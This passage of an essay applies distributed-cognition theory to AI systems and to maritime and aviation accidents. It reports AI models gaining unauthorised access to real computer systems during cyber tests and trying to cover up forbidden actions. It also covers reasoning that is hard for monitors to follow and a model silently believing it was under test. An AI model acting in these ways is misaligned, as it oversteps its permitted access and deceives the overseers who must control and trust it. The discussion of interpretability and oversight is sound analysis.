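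G has distributed knowledge of *p* in *w* if and only if *p* is true in every situation that all members of G consider possible in *w*

*Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality* (Heersmink, 2016) repeats an example from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Person A knows that either the car is in the garage or Jill has it. Person B knows that the car is not in the garage.

| Situation | Can A rule it out? | Can B rule it out? | Still possible when combined? |
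|---|---|---|---|
| The car is in the garage | No | Yes | No |
| Jill has the car | No | No | Yes |
| The car is somewhere else | Yes | No | No |

Only one situation is left, so A and B have distributed knowledge that Jill has the car, although neither of them knows it. By the logicians' definition, this would be true even if A and B had never met. But Heersmink says that new knowledge arises only when what A knows and what B knows are integrated in the right way. The disagreement disappears if we separate three conditions:

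- **The pieces exist.** A and B each know their part, but they never talk.
- **A process has joined them.** A and B each type what they know into a computer, which works out that Jill has the car and saves the answer in a file that nobody opens.
- **Someone grasps the result.** B opens the file and phones Jill.

A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if its members together know enough to work it out, even if no one has yet done so. On the *Palau*, the crew had distributed knowledge of the ship's position as soon as the bearing takers had read their scales, because the plotter already knew where the landmarks were on the chart. The crew then used the phone circuit, the log and pencil lines to combine this information, and the plotter understood the result.

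The definition also leaves out the work of reasoning. The product of 343 and 822 is 281,946 in every possible situation, so by this standard a child knows the answer before calculating it. Hutchins studied that work, specifically how people and instruments get from scattered information to an answer that somebody can use.

Distributed knowledge, in the logicians' sense, can include things the members would not know even if they told each other everything. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) calls it a misconception to equate distributed knowledge with what the members would know after such an exchange, and Floridi's example shows why. The sentence "Jill has the car, and A doesn't know it" is true in the only situation left in the table, so it is distributed knowledge. But once A and B have told each other everything, A knows who has the car and the sentence is false. *Varieties of Distributed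 Knowledge* (2025) finds that anything a group could learn through full communication is also distributed knowledge, but not the other way round. The difference can matter when the fact is about who knows what, such as "the fuel gauge is faulty and the captain doesn't know".

Understanding is harder to pool than knowledge. If I tell you that the next train arrives at 4:15, you know it too, but a teacher can explain how type 2 diabetes works and the students may still not understand. Some philosophers reply that people can pass on understanding just as easily in the right conditions. If you ask why I am late and I answer "traffic", you understand at once, because you already know how traffic delays people. On this view, an engineer could quickly explain a sensor's weakness to a navigator who has used similar sensors, but might need weeks to explain it to a lawyer. A group whose members share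 little background may therefore struggle to pool their understanding even if they are willing to talk.

### Understanding by a system and understanding of it

Even if a crew did understand something as a group, we would still have to ask what it understood. The philosopher John Greco separates the object of understanding from its vehicle, meaning whatever represents that object to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a car's fuel gauge. A driver who looks at the gauge forms a belief about the fuel, and the gauge is only the vehicle for that belief. The driver could think about the gauge instead, but that is a different subject, and knowing that the tank is half full doesn't help the driver work out why the needle has stuck.

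The crew's computation is about the ship's position, and the alidade, the log, the chart and the sailors who pass the numbers along are the means of carrying it out. The tracing condition, by contrast, requires someone to understand the system itself. A system can therefore produce excellent answers about the world without anyone understanding the system.

Ratti makes the same demand of science. At least one scientist must be able to trace how a method or instrument works, by the standards of their field. When biologists copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, for example, somebody should be able to explain how the procedure led to the result. Ratti treats this as a matter of degree, and notes that a traceable method isn't necessarily a good one, though being able to trace it makes it easier to find out if it is bad.

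Real crews usually understand their system much better than the four sailors who learned by rote. Senior members have done the junior jobs, so they can often tell how a number went wrong or see that a novice is using the wrong method. The log and the pencil lines also let people review a fix after they have used it. When the gyrocompass failed, the crew had to work with the separate parts of a true bearing, which the instrument had combined for them.

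Under the tracing condition, the person who understands why a gyrocompass settles on north can be a designer ashore. But somebody must also know how the compass behaves as part of the whole system, and neither its designer nor the sailor reading it necessarily does.

The rote crew has no senior members and no experience of breakdowns, yet on an ordinary day it gets the same fix as a real crew. So an organisation could lose much of its understanding of its own system, perhaps because experienced people retire, without its routine results getting worse.

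### Can a group understand what none of its members do?

Boyd makes a case that a group can itself understand something. People often say that a laboratory or a working group understands something, and they consult such groups as experts. Groups can also explain things and solve new problems that no single member could solve. Boyd thinks group understanding may be the best explanation for this evidence, but doesn't regard the evidence as proof.

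Boyd argues that the members of a group can understand something that the group does not. In Boyd's example, two historians disagree about why Rome fell. One blames invading tribes and the other blames corruption. If each cause was enough by itself, both historians partly understand the fall of Rome, but as a pair they cannot give one consistent explanation. Boyd uses the example to argue against the simplest theory of group understanding, which is that a group understands something when most of its members do.

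It is harder to show that a group can understand something that its members don't. Understanding seems to require someone to grasp how the reasons fit together, and it is unclear how a group could do that. Boyd compares a group's grasp to several friends pulling a man out of a fast river with a rope that none of them could hold alone. Boyd suggests that a group grasps something if the reasons are represented somewhere in the group and its members rely on each other. They must recognise that they are working towards a shared goal they could not reach alone.

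Boyd imagines two garages that both employ specialists in engines, brakes and wheel alignment, and both return cars in working order. At Dependable Autobody, the specialists trust each other and communicate. At Dysfunctional Autobody, they don't get on and keep redoing each other's checks. If a car's brakes and alignment together cause an odd noise, Boyd thinks only Dependable Autobody could understand the cause and explain it to the owner.

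The garage example doesn't quite show that understanding can belong to a group. If the brake and alignment specialists discuss the noise and then explain it to the owner, at least one of them probably understands it. If they never put the two faults together, it is hard to see what the garage has understood. Boyd replies that no mechanic understands how to fix a whole car, so this understanding must belong to the group. But this assumes that someone or something must understand the whole job, when each mechanic could understand just a part of it.

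Trust is also a doubtful sign of understanding. Pilots check each other's figures even when they get on well. The specialists at Dependable Autobody take each other's skills for granted, and Boyd's conditions don't require any of them to know how one part of the work could spoil another. Even if the garage understands cars, it may not understand how its own procedures could fail.

Boyd also cites the *Palau*, concluding that no one crew member had all the knowledge needed to navigate it safely. But in the supporting passage, Hutchins says that nobody acting alone could have kept control of the ship and brought it to anchor. This is a different claim, because one person can know how to do a job that takes several people, such as carrying a piano downstairs.

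In *Collective Understanding*, Delarivière (2020) sets a stricter test, on which understanding something means having enough of the relevant abilities, so memorising a few correct answers doesn't count. The understanding belongs to the group if treating it as a single thinker, with its own beliefs and methods, helps us predict or explain what it does, and we can't easily get the same explanation by looking at its members individually.

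Delarivière compares imaginary groups that do equally well in an exam. In one class, each person adds their own answers, and there is no reason to treat the class as a thinker. In another, the class writes down whatever most of its members agree on. Its answers are coherent, but "the class believes" is only shorthand for what most members believe. At the other extreme, the inhabitants of a planet each act as one neuron, so that together they work exactly like an expert's brain. Delarivière argues that the planet, rather than its inhabitants, understands the answers, since explaining them through what the inhabitants believe would be as hopeless as explaining an expert's answers neuron by neuron.

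Delarivière leaves open whether any real group qualifies. An ordinary fix on the *Palau* probably doesn't, because we can easily say who measured each bearing, who wrote it down and who drew the line. The unplanned division of labour after the gyrocompass failed is a better candidate, though the sailors' local adjustments may explain that too.

Sceptics think none of this requires a group mind. Ludwig argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that when we say a group solved a problem, we need only mean that several people brought about the solution, even if none of them could have done so alone. The same account fits Boyd's rope, where the friends pull the man out and the group is not an additional puller. Pritchard (2022) adds in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* that an individual's knowledge can depend heavily on other people's thinking and still be that individual's.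 Anyone who says the knowledge belongs only to the group has to show that this simpler description fails. It seems to work for the plotter, who knows the ship's position with a great deal of help.

Groups may also lack the self-monitoring that the third test requires. In an essay summarised by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Joëlle Proust points out that group attitudes lack the monitoring for errors and inconsistencies that we expect of individual beliefs. Navigation teams do catch their errors, but through particular people who notice that something is wrong.

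On present evidence the sceptics have the better case about ships and cockpits, though Delarivière's planet suggests that group understanding is possible. Group understanding would not help to meet the tracing condition, however, because that condition requires a human being who understands. The planet could pass an exam in marine engineering even if none of its inhabitants knew what a ship was. If its answers began to go wrong, the inhabitants might all be unable to explain why.

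## Which AI systems work like a crew?

The four sailors who navigate by rote handle symbols much as a digital computer does, copying and combining them by fixed rules without needing to know what they stand for. In the last chapter of *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins gave a historical reason for this similarity. He told the history of cognitive science twice, first as the field's dominant school would tell it and then as someone who studies culture would.

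Computers are usually said to have given psychologists a model of the mind by showing how a machine could reason by manipulating symbols. Hutchins asked what the computer itself was a model of. The mathematician Alan Turing started from a person calculating on paper when he worked out in 1936 what a computing machine would have to do. (A "computer" at that time was usually a person who did calculations.) Turing's clerk looks at a few symbols at a time, writes or erases one, and moves on according to a rule. The clerk can leave, forget the whole job and resume it later from a written note of instructions.

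Hutchins read Turing as describing a small social system made up of a person and the symbols, rules and writing materials that other people had devised. The machine reproduced what this system could do and left out the person. AI researchers then mistook the machine for a model of what happens inside one person's head. Hutchins treated the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" in the same way. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Hutchins held that the man and the whole room have different abilities, as one rote sailor and the rote crew do.

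This history is convincing about where computers came from, but it is weaker evidence about minds, because a process that people first carried out on paper might also go on in their heads. It also concerns programs made of explicit symbols and rules, which dominated AI research for decades. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that learn from examples, and Hutchins used small networks to represent individual minds. But engineers now surround these networks with written notes, instructions and tools, deliberately building the kind of arrangement that Hutchins thought their predecessors had copied without noticing.

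Whether Hutchins's methods carry over depends on what counts as the AI system. It could be a person using an AI tool, the organisation that builds a model, a team of AI agents, or the neural network alone. On the *Palau*, the crew could see or hear most of the representations, and each job passed on information in a fixed format. Most crew members had done the jobs that fed into their own, and anyone who noticed an error could usually speak up in time. An AI system may have only some of these features.

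### A person using an AI tool

Suppose the second pilot of the MD-80 asks an AI assistant for the landing speeds instead of opening the booklet of speed cards. The assistant answers 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. Both pilots can see the question and the answer, but not how the assistant got from one to the other. It might have looked the speeds up in a manual, calculated them, or produced four plausible numbers, and the reply would look the same. A speed card at least shows which weight its speeds are for.

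Written working helps users check a model's answer. A model multiplying 343 by 822 can write out 686, 6,860 and 274,400, which the user can check row by row, or it can write only the answer, 281,946. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. However, a model can write down one line of reasoning and rely on another, and newer models depend less on writing it out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI, a rival company, has also found the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

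The interface is also looser than on a ship. A bearing is always three digits, and the log has a place for each landmark. A typed question has no such format, so when a pilot asks for "landing speeds for our weight", the assistant has to work out which weight the pilot means. Crews have had accidents and near misses because they confused the take-off weight with the weight without fuel. A form that asks for the gross weight and displays it next to the speeds would do what the card did.

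A ship's plotter has usually taken bearings, but no pilot has done an AI assistant's job. Pilots know that a tired colleague may swap two digits, but a model may make errors unlike a person's, and what pilots learn about those errors may be out of date when the next version arrives.

Asking the assistant a second time is also a weak check, like comparing two dials that the crew set from the same card. Opening the booklet is a good check, but a pilot who opens it every time hardly needs the assistant. The assistant is more useful for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

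Hutchins's approach works well for the pilot and the assistant because it shows where a representation is no longer visible and where a second source would help. It misleads if it encourages the pilot to think of the assistant as another crew member. In the simulator, the captain's silence alerted the first officer, but an assistant that only responds to questions would have had no occasion to notice the silence.

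### The organisation that builds a model

A company that builds a model leaves many written records, including code, training settings, test results and messages. An investigator with access to these could follow a decision through the company much as Hutchins followed a bearing across the bridge. But the records are not all in one place, and a poor choice of training data may cause no visible trouble for months, whereas a plotter sees within minutes that three bearing lines don't meet.

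Some of the interfaces are between organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses several incidents from that summer. On July 30, the company had reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards for these tests, and they reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured.

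Running a model without safeguards can be sensible if the test is sealed off, and a faulty network setting may be harmless if the model has its safeguards. The danger came from combining the missing safeguards with the faulty setting. Seeing it required knowing both how the model would run and what the test environment would let it reach, but different organisations held these two facts. On the *Palau*, the recorder repeated each bearing aloud, so several people could hear a mistake made in passing information from one job to another.

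A better interface would not have prevented every incident. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but this time the testers had given it internet access on purpose. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Hutchins's method suits the operational failure, because one can trace a setting from the person who chose it to the people who relied on it. It is much less useful for explaining motivated reasoning inside a model.

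Anthropic was reporting on its own incidents, which is a reason to want an independent check. It planned a review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This resembles comparing a visual fix with a radar position, provided that the reviewers don't depend entirely on records Anthropic selected.

The weakest part of the comparison is what people know about each other's jobs. An AI company that hires specialists does not automatically get the overlap that the Navy's career path produced. A security engineer may never have trained a model, and the researcher who trained it may never have configured a network. A manager who imagines the company as a crew may assume that someone further along will recognise a mistake, when that person has never seen the work that produced it. (Who should then answer for the mistake is a separate question.)

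### A team of AI agents

Among the four candidates, a team of AI agents looks most like the *Palau*. An agent, in this sense, is a language model that can take actions, observe the results and adapt. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, put it as a sum:

agentic language model = language model + harness

The harness is ordinary computer code around the model. It assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools the model calls for, tracks the state of the work, and repeats the cycle until the task is done.

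Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, explain why engineers move part of an agent's work outside the model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and by itself it retains little or nothing between sessions. It tends to work out long procedures afresh instead of carrying them out the same way each time. Its exchanges with tools and other agents are fragile if they rely on free-form text. To deal with these problems, engineers use memory files, written procedures called skills, and protocols that fix the format of each request.

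Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to add a feature to a large program, test it and submit the change. Without outside help, the model must keep the program's structure, the project's conventions and its own progress in one fragile stretch of text. With that help, a memory file records the project's history, a skill document sets out the conventions, and the harness checks each output and deals with failures. The model may be the same in both cases, but the task changes, just as a shopping list turns remembering what to buy into recognising it on a page. Zhou and colleagues take this idea from the psychologist Donald Norman, and it matches Hutchins's conclusion about the three-minute rule. A memory file also serves the same purpose as the note that Turing's clerk left behind.

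Zhou and colleagues accept the older tradition's view that where to draw the line between an agent and its surroundings is a design choice that affects performance, but they decline to commit to its stronger claims about what minds are. This seems right for engineering purposes, since a memory file makes the agent more reliable whether or not it is part of a mind.

Memory files, messages and tool calls are mostly text, so an investigator can read them, and a protocol can define its fields as strictly as the Navy's bearing book did. But memory and skills share the limited space in the model's input, so a longer record of the work can crowd out the instructions for doing it. The bridge didn't have this problem, because the plotter's skill with the hoey didn't depend on the length of the logbook.

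The agents may also overlap too much. If they are all copies of one model, each could do any other's job, a more complete overlap than the Navy's career path produced. But copies are likely to share blind spots, so if one misses a flaw, the others may miss it too.

### When each agent holds part of the answer

A team can also fail to use what its members know. Suppose three agents have to choose between two repairs, A and B, for a fault in a ship's navigation software. All three know that A is quick to install and easy to undo. Only the first agent knows that B also works on older ships, only the second knows that B leaves the log format unchanged, and only the third knows that B still works if the gyrocompass fails.

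If every advantage counts equally, each agent prefers A, because it knows of two points for A and only one for B. Together, the agents know of two points for A and three for B. The team therefore has distributed knowledge that B has more in its favour, but it would vote unanimously for A. Discussion may not help, because the agents will probably start with the two facts they all know, and once all three agree, there seems to be nothing left to discuss.

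Psychologists call this arrangement of facts a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in 1985 in experiments with human groups, which tended to discuss the information their members already shared and so missed the better option. An experimenter can test AI agents the same way by giving all five facts to a single agent, dividing them among three others, and comparing the choices. Any difference measures what the team loses by having its information divided, separately from how well each agent reasons.

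The navigation team's procedure avoids this problem because bearing takers report bearings and don't vote on where the ship is. If they voted, each would have to form an opinion from a single line of position, and the plotter would have no lines to cross. A team of agents could follow the same rule by having every agent write its facts into a shared file before any states a preference. This works only if the agents can tell which of their facts matter. A bearing taker knows that the plotter needs a three-digit bearing, but an agent with a thousand pages of documents has to judge which facts the others lack.

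### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, a team of agents solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that they can, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and found it about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents.

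Staff decided how to divide the work, asking some groups to prove that breakdown is impossible and others to prove that it happens. They also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved a related one, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and only later used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. Keeping the groups apart at first should reduce the risk of the early agreement seen in Hutchins's simulated groups. OpenAI gives no comparison with a team that shared everything from the start, so it is unknown how much the separation helped.

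The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, an average of about 500 a minute. Someone who read one message every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than ten months to read them all. The agents also produced about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words. If a token is three-quarters of a word, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take over 700 years. On the *Palau*, nobody followed every step because the steps happened in different places. The agents' whole record can be stored on one computer, but it is too long for any person to follow.

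People can know that the result is correct without following the proof. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Lean is a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the ones before. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run this check, so nobody needs to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the verification gives mathematicians confidence in the result.

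Lean tests each step against fixed rules, which is a much stronger check than a small triangle on a chart, because errors that agree can also produce a small triangle. Even if ten thousand copies of a model shared a blind spot and agreed on a false step, Lean would still reject it. People must confirm that the theorem in the Lean file matches the prize problem, but they only need to read the definitions and the final statement to do this, not the whole proof.

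Readers can understand the published proof as well as check it. OpenAI describes a swirl of fluid that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks. Several terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel each other so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. A mathematician can study why this happens without reading any of the agents' messages to each other.

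Other questions do depend on how the agents found the proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems and put their drafts into Codex. Willison (2026) recounts that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their Codex sessions and, by Buckmaster's account, got no answer. OpenAI has stated publicly that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Lean has no bearing on this dispute. To settle it, someone would have to trace what went into the training, which is the kind of task Hutchins's method is for.

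Few important results in a cockpit or a hospital can be checked this way. A program can confirm that the landing speeds match the weight on the load sheet, but not that the weight itself is correct.

### The neural network itself

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which each of its many layers transforms in turn. Hutchins's definition of computation, as representations passing from one medium to another, seems to allow us to see the layers, or the units within them, as a crew that hands a computation along.

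Hutchins could read the log and the chart because sailors had agreed on what digits such as 045 stood for, and a newcomer could ask. Researchers who study a neural network can record every number in it exactly, but they can't interpret most of them. Training adjusts the network's internal settings over and over until the output improves, and nobody writes down what any activation stands for.

The other comparisons between a crew and a neural network are no stronger. The interface between two layers fixes how many numbers pass across it, but not what they mean. A unit has not learned to do what its neighbour does and cannot detect its neighbour's errors. A network may well contain parts that compensate for one another, but it has nothing equivalent to the crew's way of catching errors.

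In one respect, though, the network is more plausibly a single cognitive system than the *Palau*. Rupert objected that the crew's representations are only signs, which do nothing until a sailor reads them. An activation affects the next layer without being read. Blomberg suggested that a group might count as an agent if it computed with representations that none of its members could read. A network comes closer to this than any ship's bridge because its parts are so unlike sailors.

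To follow a computation inside a network, researchers therefore have to infer what its activations represent. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its earlier methods captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts. Some of what it captured might have come from the tools rather than the model. Understanding what it captured took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words.

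Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of a language model to translate activations into words and back. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the activation were (0.2, 1.3, −0.7) and the second copy produced (0.3, 1.2, −0.7), the squared error would be 0.01 + 0.01 + 0, or 0.02. (Real activations have far more than three numbers.) Training rewards both copies for making this error small.

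However, training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. If a recorder and a plotter privately agreed to say "tower" when they meant the chimney, the plotter would draw every line correctly, but anyone listening would be misled. Two copies of a model could in principle settle on a similar code. The evidence so far is more encouraging. The descriptions became more informative as training went on, and in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

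Another method identifies the concepts that a middle layer represents by estimating how small changes in that layer would affect the model's output. The original version averages the estimates from many places in many texts, but a few very noisy estimates can distort the average. For example, nine estimates of +2 and one of −28 average −1, which has the wrong sign. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations into clusters and largely discard those that give poor readings. In their tests, the new version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. It still needs a filter to remove spurious words, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

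Such tools have improved, but researchers have become less hopeful of a complete account. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking the network into parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey explains that by December 2026 the team had turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at several levels of abstraction. Investigators needed this work because models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions forbade, and explaining such behaviour often requires knowing what the model was "thinking". Smith and seven co-authors wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, that Google DeepMind's team had also moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more practical problems.

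An investigator can now get some evidence about the inside of a network, but it differs in kind from the logbook that Hutchins could quote. A description of an activation is more like a single line of position from an instrument that nobody has fully calibrated, so it needs to be checked against another source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what their method had found in Claude Opus 4.6 against other methods that did not rely on it.

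## Who is held to answer when a crew and its automation fail?

Investigators can sometimes show that a crew and its automation had, between them, the information needed to prevent an accident. Someone then has to decide who should answer for it. After a cruise ship ran aground in 1995, an airliner crashed in 2009 and a naval ship was lost in 2024, the authorities looked for responsibility in quite different places.

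### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

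The ship got its position from a GPS receiver. Within about an hour of leaving Bermuda, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver lost its signal and switched to dead reckoning, which means estimating a position from the last known one using only heading and speed. Dead reckoning ignores wind and current, which carried the ship 17 miles sideways over about 33 hours. That drift is only half a knot. For a ship doing 14 knots, it is like steering about 2° off course.

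Plenty of information on the bridge could have revealed the drift. The receiver showed "DR" on its small display and marked the positions it sent out as invalid. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system that didn't depend on satellites, was working properly. Fishermen who could see the ship also radioed to ask about a cruise ship at its true position, but nobody on the *Royal Majesty* answered.

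The NTSB (1997) explained in a letter about the accident that the autopilot used the receiver's positions, but its makers had not programmed it to notice when the receiver changed mode or marked its positions invalid. The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own estimate and would have sounded an alarm if the two had moved apart. But both the receiver and the autopilot were estimating from heading and speed, so their positions drifted together and always agreed. The MD-80's pilots would have had the same problem if they had set both airspeed dials from the wrong card.

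The officers could have discovered that this agreement was misleading by plotting a Loran-C position, but they plotted the GPS position every hour and did not compare the two. They also made the landmarks fit the position they expected. The chief officer saw a radar echo roughly where he expected the first buoy of the approach to Boston and took it for that buoy, but it was a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master, when asked, that he had.

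The NTSB determines the causes of accidents but cannot punish anyone. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line lists the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system and the company's failure to train them in it as causes. The full finding also cites deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. It does not mention the master, although he commanded the ship. He had asked the right question about the buoy and received a false answer.

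The design deficiencies mattered beyond this ship. The manufacturer told Lloyd's List that at least 200 other vessels had the same bridge system, according to The Royal Gazette's *A loose wire led to Majesty grounding*. The NTSB urgently advised operators to review such systems.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the sea floor.

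Ice crystals had blocked the pitot tubes, the probes used to measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the readings had become unreliable. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 feet and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with both engines still working.

The blocked probes misled the pilots for only about a minute. After that, the cockpit contained most of the information they needed to recognise a stall. The altimeter showed the aircraft losing height fast while the nose was up, and a stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. One of them, the pilot flying, also knew the most useful fact, which was that he was pulling the stick back.

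The other pilot could not easily tell that the pilot flying was holding the nose up, because the two sidesticks on an A330 are not linked and neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. The captain was resting when the trouble began. He came back about a minute and a half later and had to work out from the instruments what had happened. Less than a minute before the impact, the pilot flying told the others that he had been holding the nose up for some time.

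The stall warning was also misleading. At very low measured airspeeds, the aircraft's computers treated the data behind the warning as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose enough for the warning to start again. A pilot who judged by the sound alone would have thought lowering the nose was causing the stall.

Some of the missing information was on the ground, where both companies knew before the crash that this type of probe could ice up. razomua.media's *17 years after AF447 disaster* (2026) describes how Air France inspected the probes more often but put off replacing them while it waited for recommendations from Airbus. Yet the BEA found that the co-pilots had never been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

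The French courts took 17 years to decide who was responsible, and they changed their answer twice. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but the prosecution appealed and both companies went on trial in 2022. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted them because it found no proof that their conduct had directly caused the crash.

The appeal court heard the case in late 2025. On 21 May 2026 it convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP reported in The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. According to the trade publication Airways, the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with known risks, including the icing and the gaps in pilot training.

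The conviction may not stand, as both companies reportedly plan to appeal (Newsday, 2026). Airbus (2026) said it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, which reviews questions of law but does not retry the facts. Airbus objects that the ruling contradicts the investigating judges' 2019 conclusions.

The acquittal and the conviction both depended on whether decisions made months earlier, by people who were not on the aircraft, had caused the crash. Both courts had the BEA's reconstruction of those 4 minutes and 23 seconds, so neither verdict depended on finding out who in the cockpit knew what. Tracing the information can help a court see where to look for responsibility, but the court still has to decide what counts as a cause and whose conduct fell short.

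### HMNZS Manawanui

The *Manawanui*, a survey and diving ship of the Royal New Zealand Navy, ran aground on 5 October 2024 while mapping the sea floor near a reef off Samoa. It sank the next day, and all 75 people on board survived.

The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the minutes before the grounding almost second by second from the bridge's recorder. The ship had azimuth thrusters, propellers on pods that rotate to point the thrust in any direction. The ship's computer pointed them in autopilot, and the officer of the watch had to switch the autopilot off to steer by hand.

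| Time | What the crew did | What the ship did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | Had put the ship in autopilot by about this time | Held a heading of 340°, towards the reef |
| 18:14:47 | Used the thruster controls to turn right | Stayed on 340° |
| 18:15:20 | Made no comment as a chart alarm began | Stayed on 340° |
| 18:15:57 | Officer of the watch: "no steering to starboard" | Stayed on 340° |
| 18:17:00 | Ordered full power astern | Thrusters pushed ahead at full power |
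| 18:17:20 | Commanding officer reached the bridge | Kept accelerating |
| 18:17:59 | Commanding officer ordered a turn | Struck the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | Switched the autopilot off | Responded to the controls again |

The officer tried to stop the ship by ordering full power astern. The orders for more power took effect, but the autopilot did not carry out the orders about direction, so the ship got full power ahead instead. At about 18:15 it was half a nautical mile from the reef and moving at about 6 knots. At that speed the crew would have had five minutes before reaching the reef, but with full power ahead they had about three.

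The crew needed to know that the autopilot was on. They had evidence of this in front of them, because the angle they ordered for the thrusters clearly differed from the actual angle. They also had a bridge card for thruster failure, and its first step was to switch from autopilot to manual control. That would have solved the problem even though no thruster had failed.

The crew did not connect the evidence with the procedure. The officer of the watch and the supervisor beside him both concluded that they had lost control of the thrusters, and they tried several other remedies. The supervisor had not finished the courses on these thrusters. The Navy also requires a "platform endorsement", a certificate that an officer understands a particular ship's systems and handling. Neither the supervisor nor the commanding officer had one for the *Manawanui*. The officer of the watch did, but the Court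 found that he had not completed the training required for it.

One officer with both the training and a valid endorsement was in the commanding officer's cabin, going over the night's orders with her. They went up to the bridge together, but the officer did not spot the problem, and the autopilot stayed on for another ten minutes. Everyone who arrived heard that the thrusters had failed. At 18:19 the commanding officer told one of her crew to look at the system "because you understand the system", but by then the whole bridge was looking for a mechanical fault.

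The engineering breakdown drills planned for that morning had not taken place. The Court heard that the ship was too close to the reef to hold them.

The Court of Inquiry decided against looking for a single root cause, because this would have drawn attention away from how several factors interacted. Besides the direct human errors, it identified 12 contributing factors, many of which arose far from the bridge. The Court found no evidence that the Navy had ever formally released the ship for survey work. The survey team had written no plan, and the ship had reported 20 personnel deficiencies in a crew of 45. As a fact-finding body, the Court could not find anyone guilty.

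On 2 March 2026 the Navy laid charges against three officers. Newstalk ZB's *Commander Yvonne Gray and two other Navy officers charged over sinking* (2026) sets them out:

- The officer of the watch faces a charge of negligently causing the ship to be lost, by turning it towards the reef and failing to disengage the autopilot in time.
- The supervisor faces a charge of negligently permitting the ship to be lost, by failing to supervise that officer properly.
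- The commanding officer faces alternative charges over being absent from the bridge within a nautical mile of a known reef, and a separate charge over the lack of a proper plan for managing the survey's risks.

These are allegations, and the commanding officer has indicated through her lawyer that she will defend the charges. The most serious charge carries up to two years in prison, according to RNZ's *Naval officers charged over HMNZS Manawanui sinking 'unprecedented'* (2026). The New Zealand Defence Force (2026) had not set a date for the court martial when it announced the charges.

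### Responsibility by office

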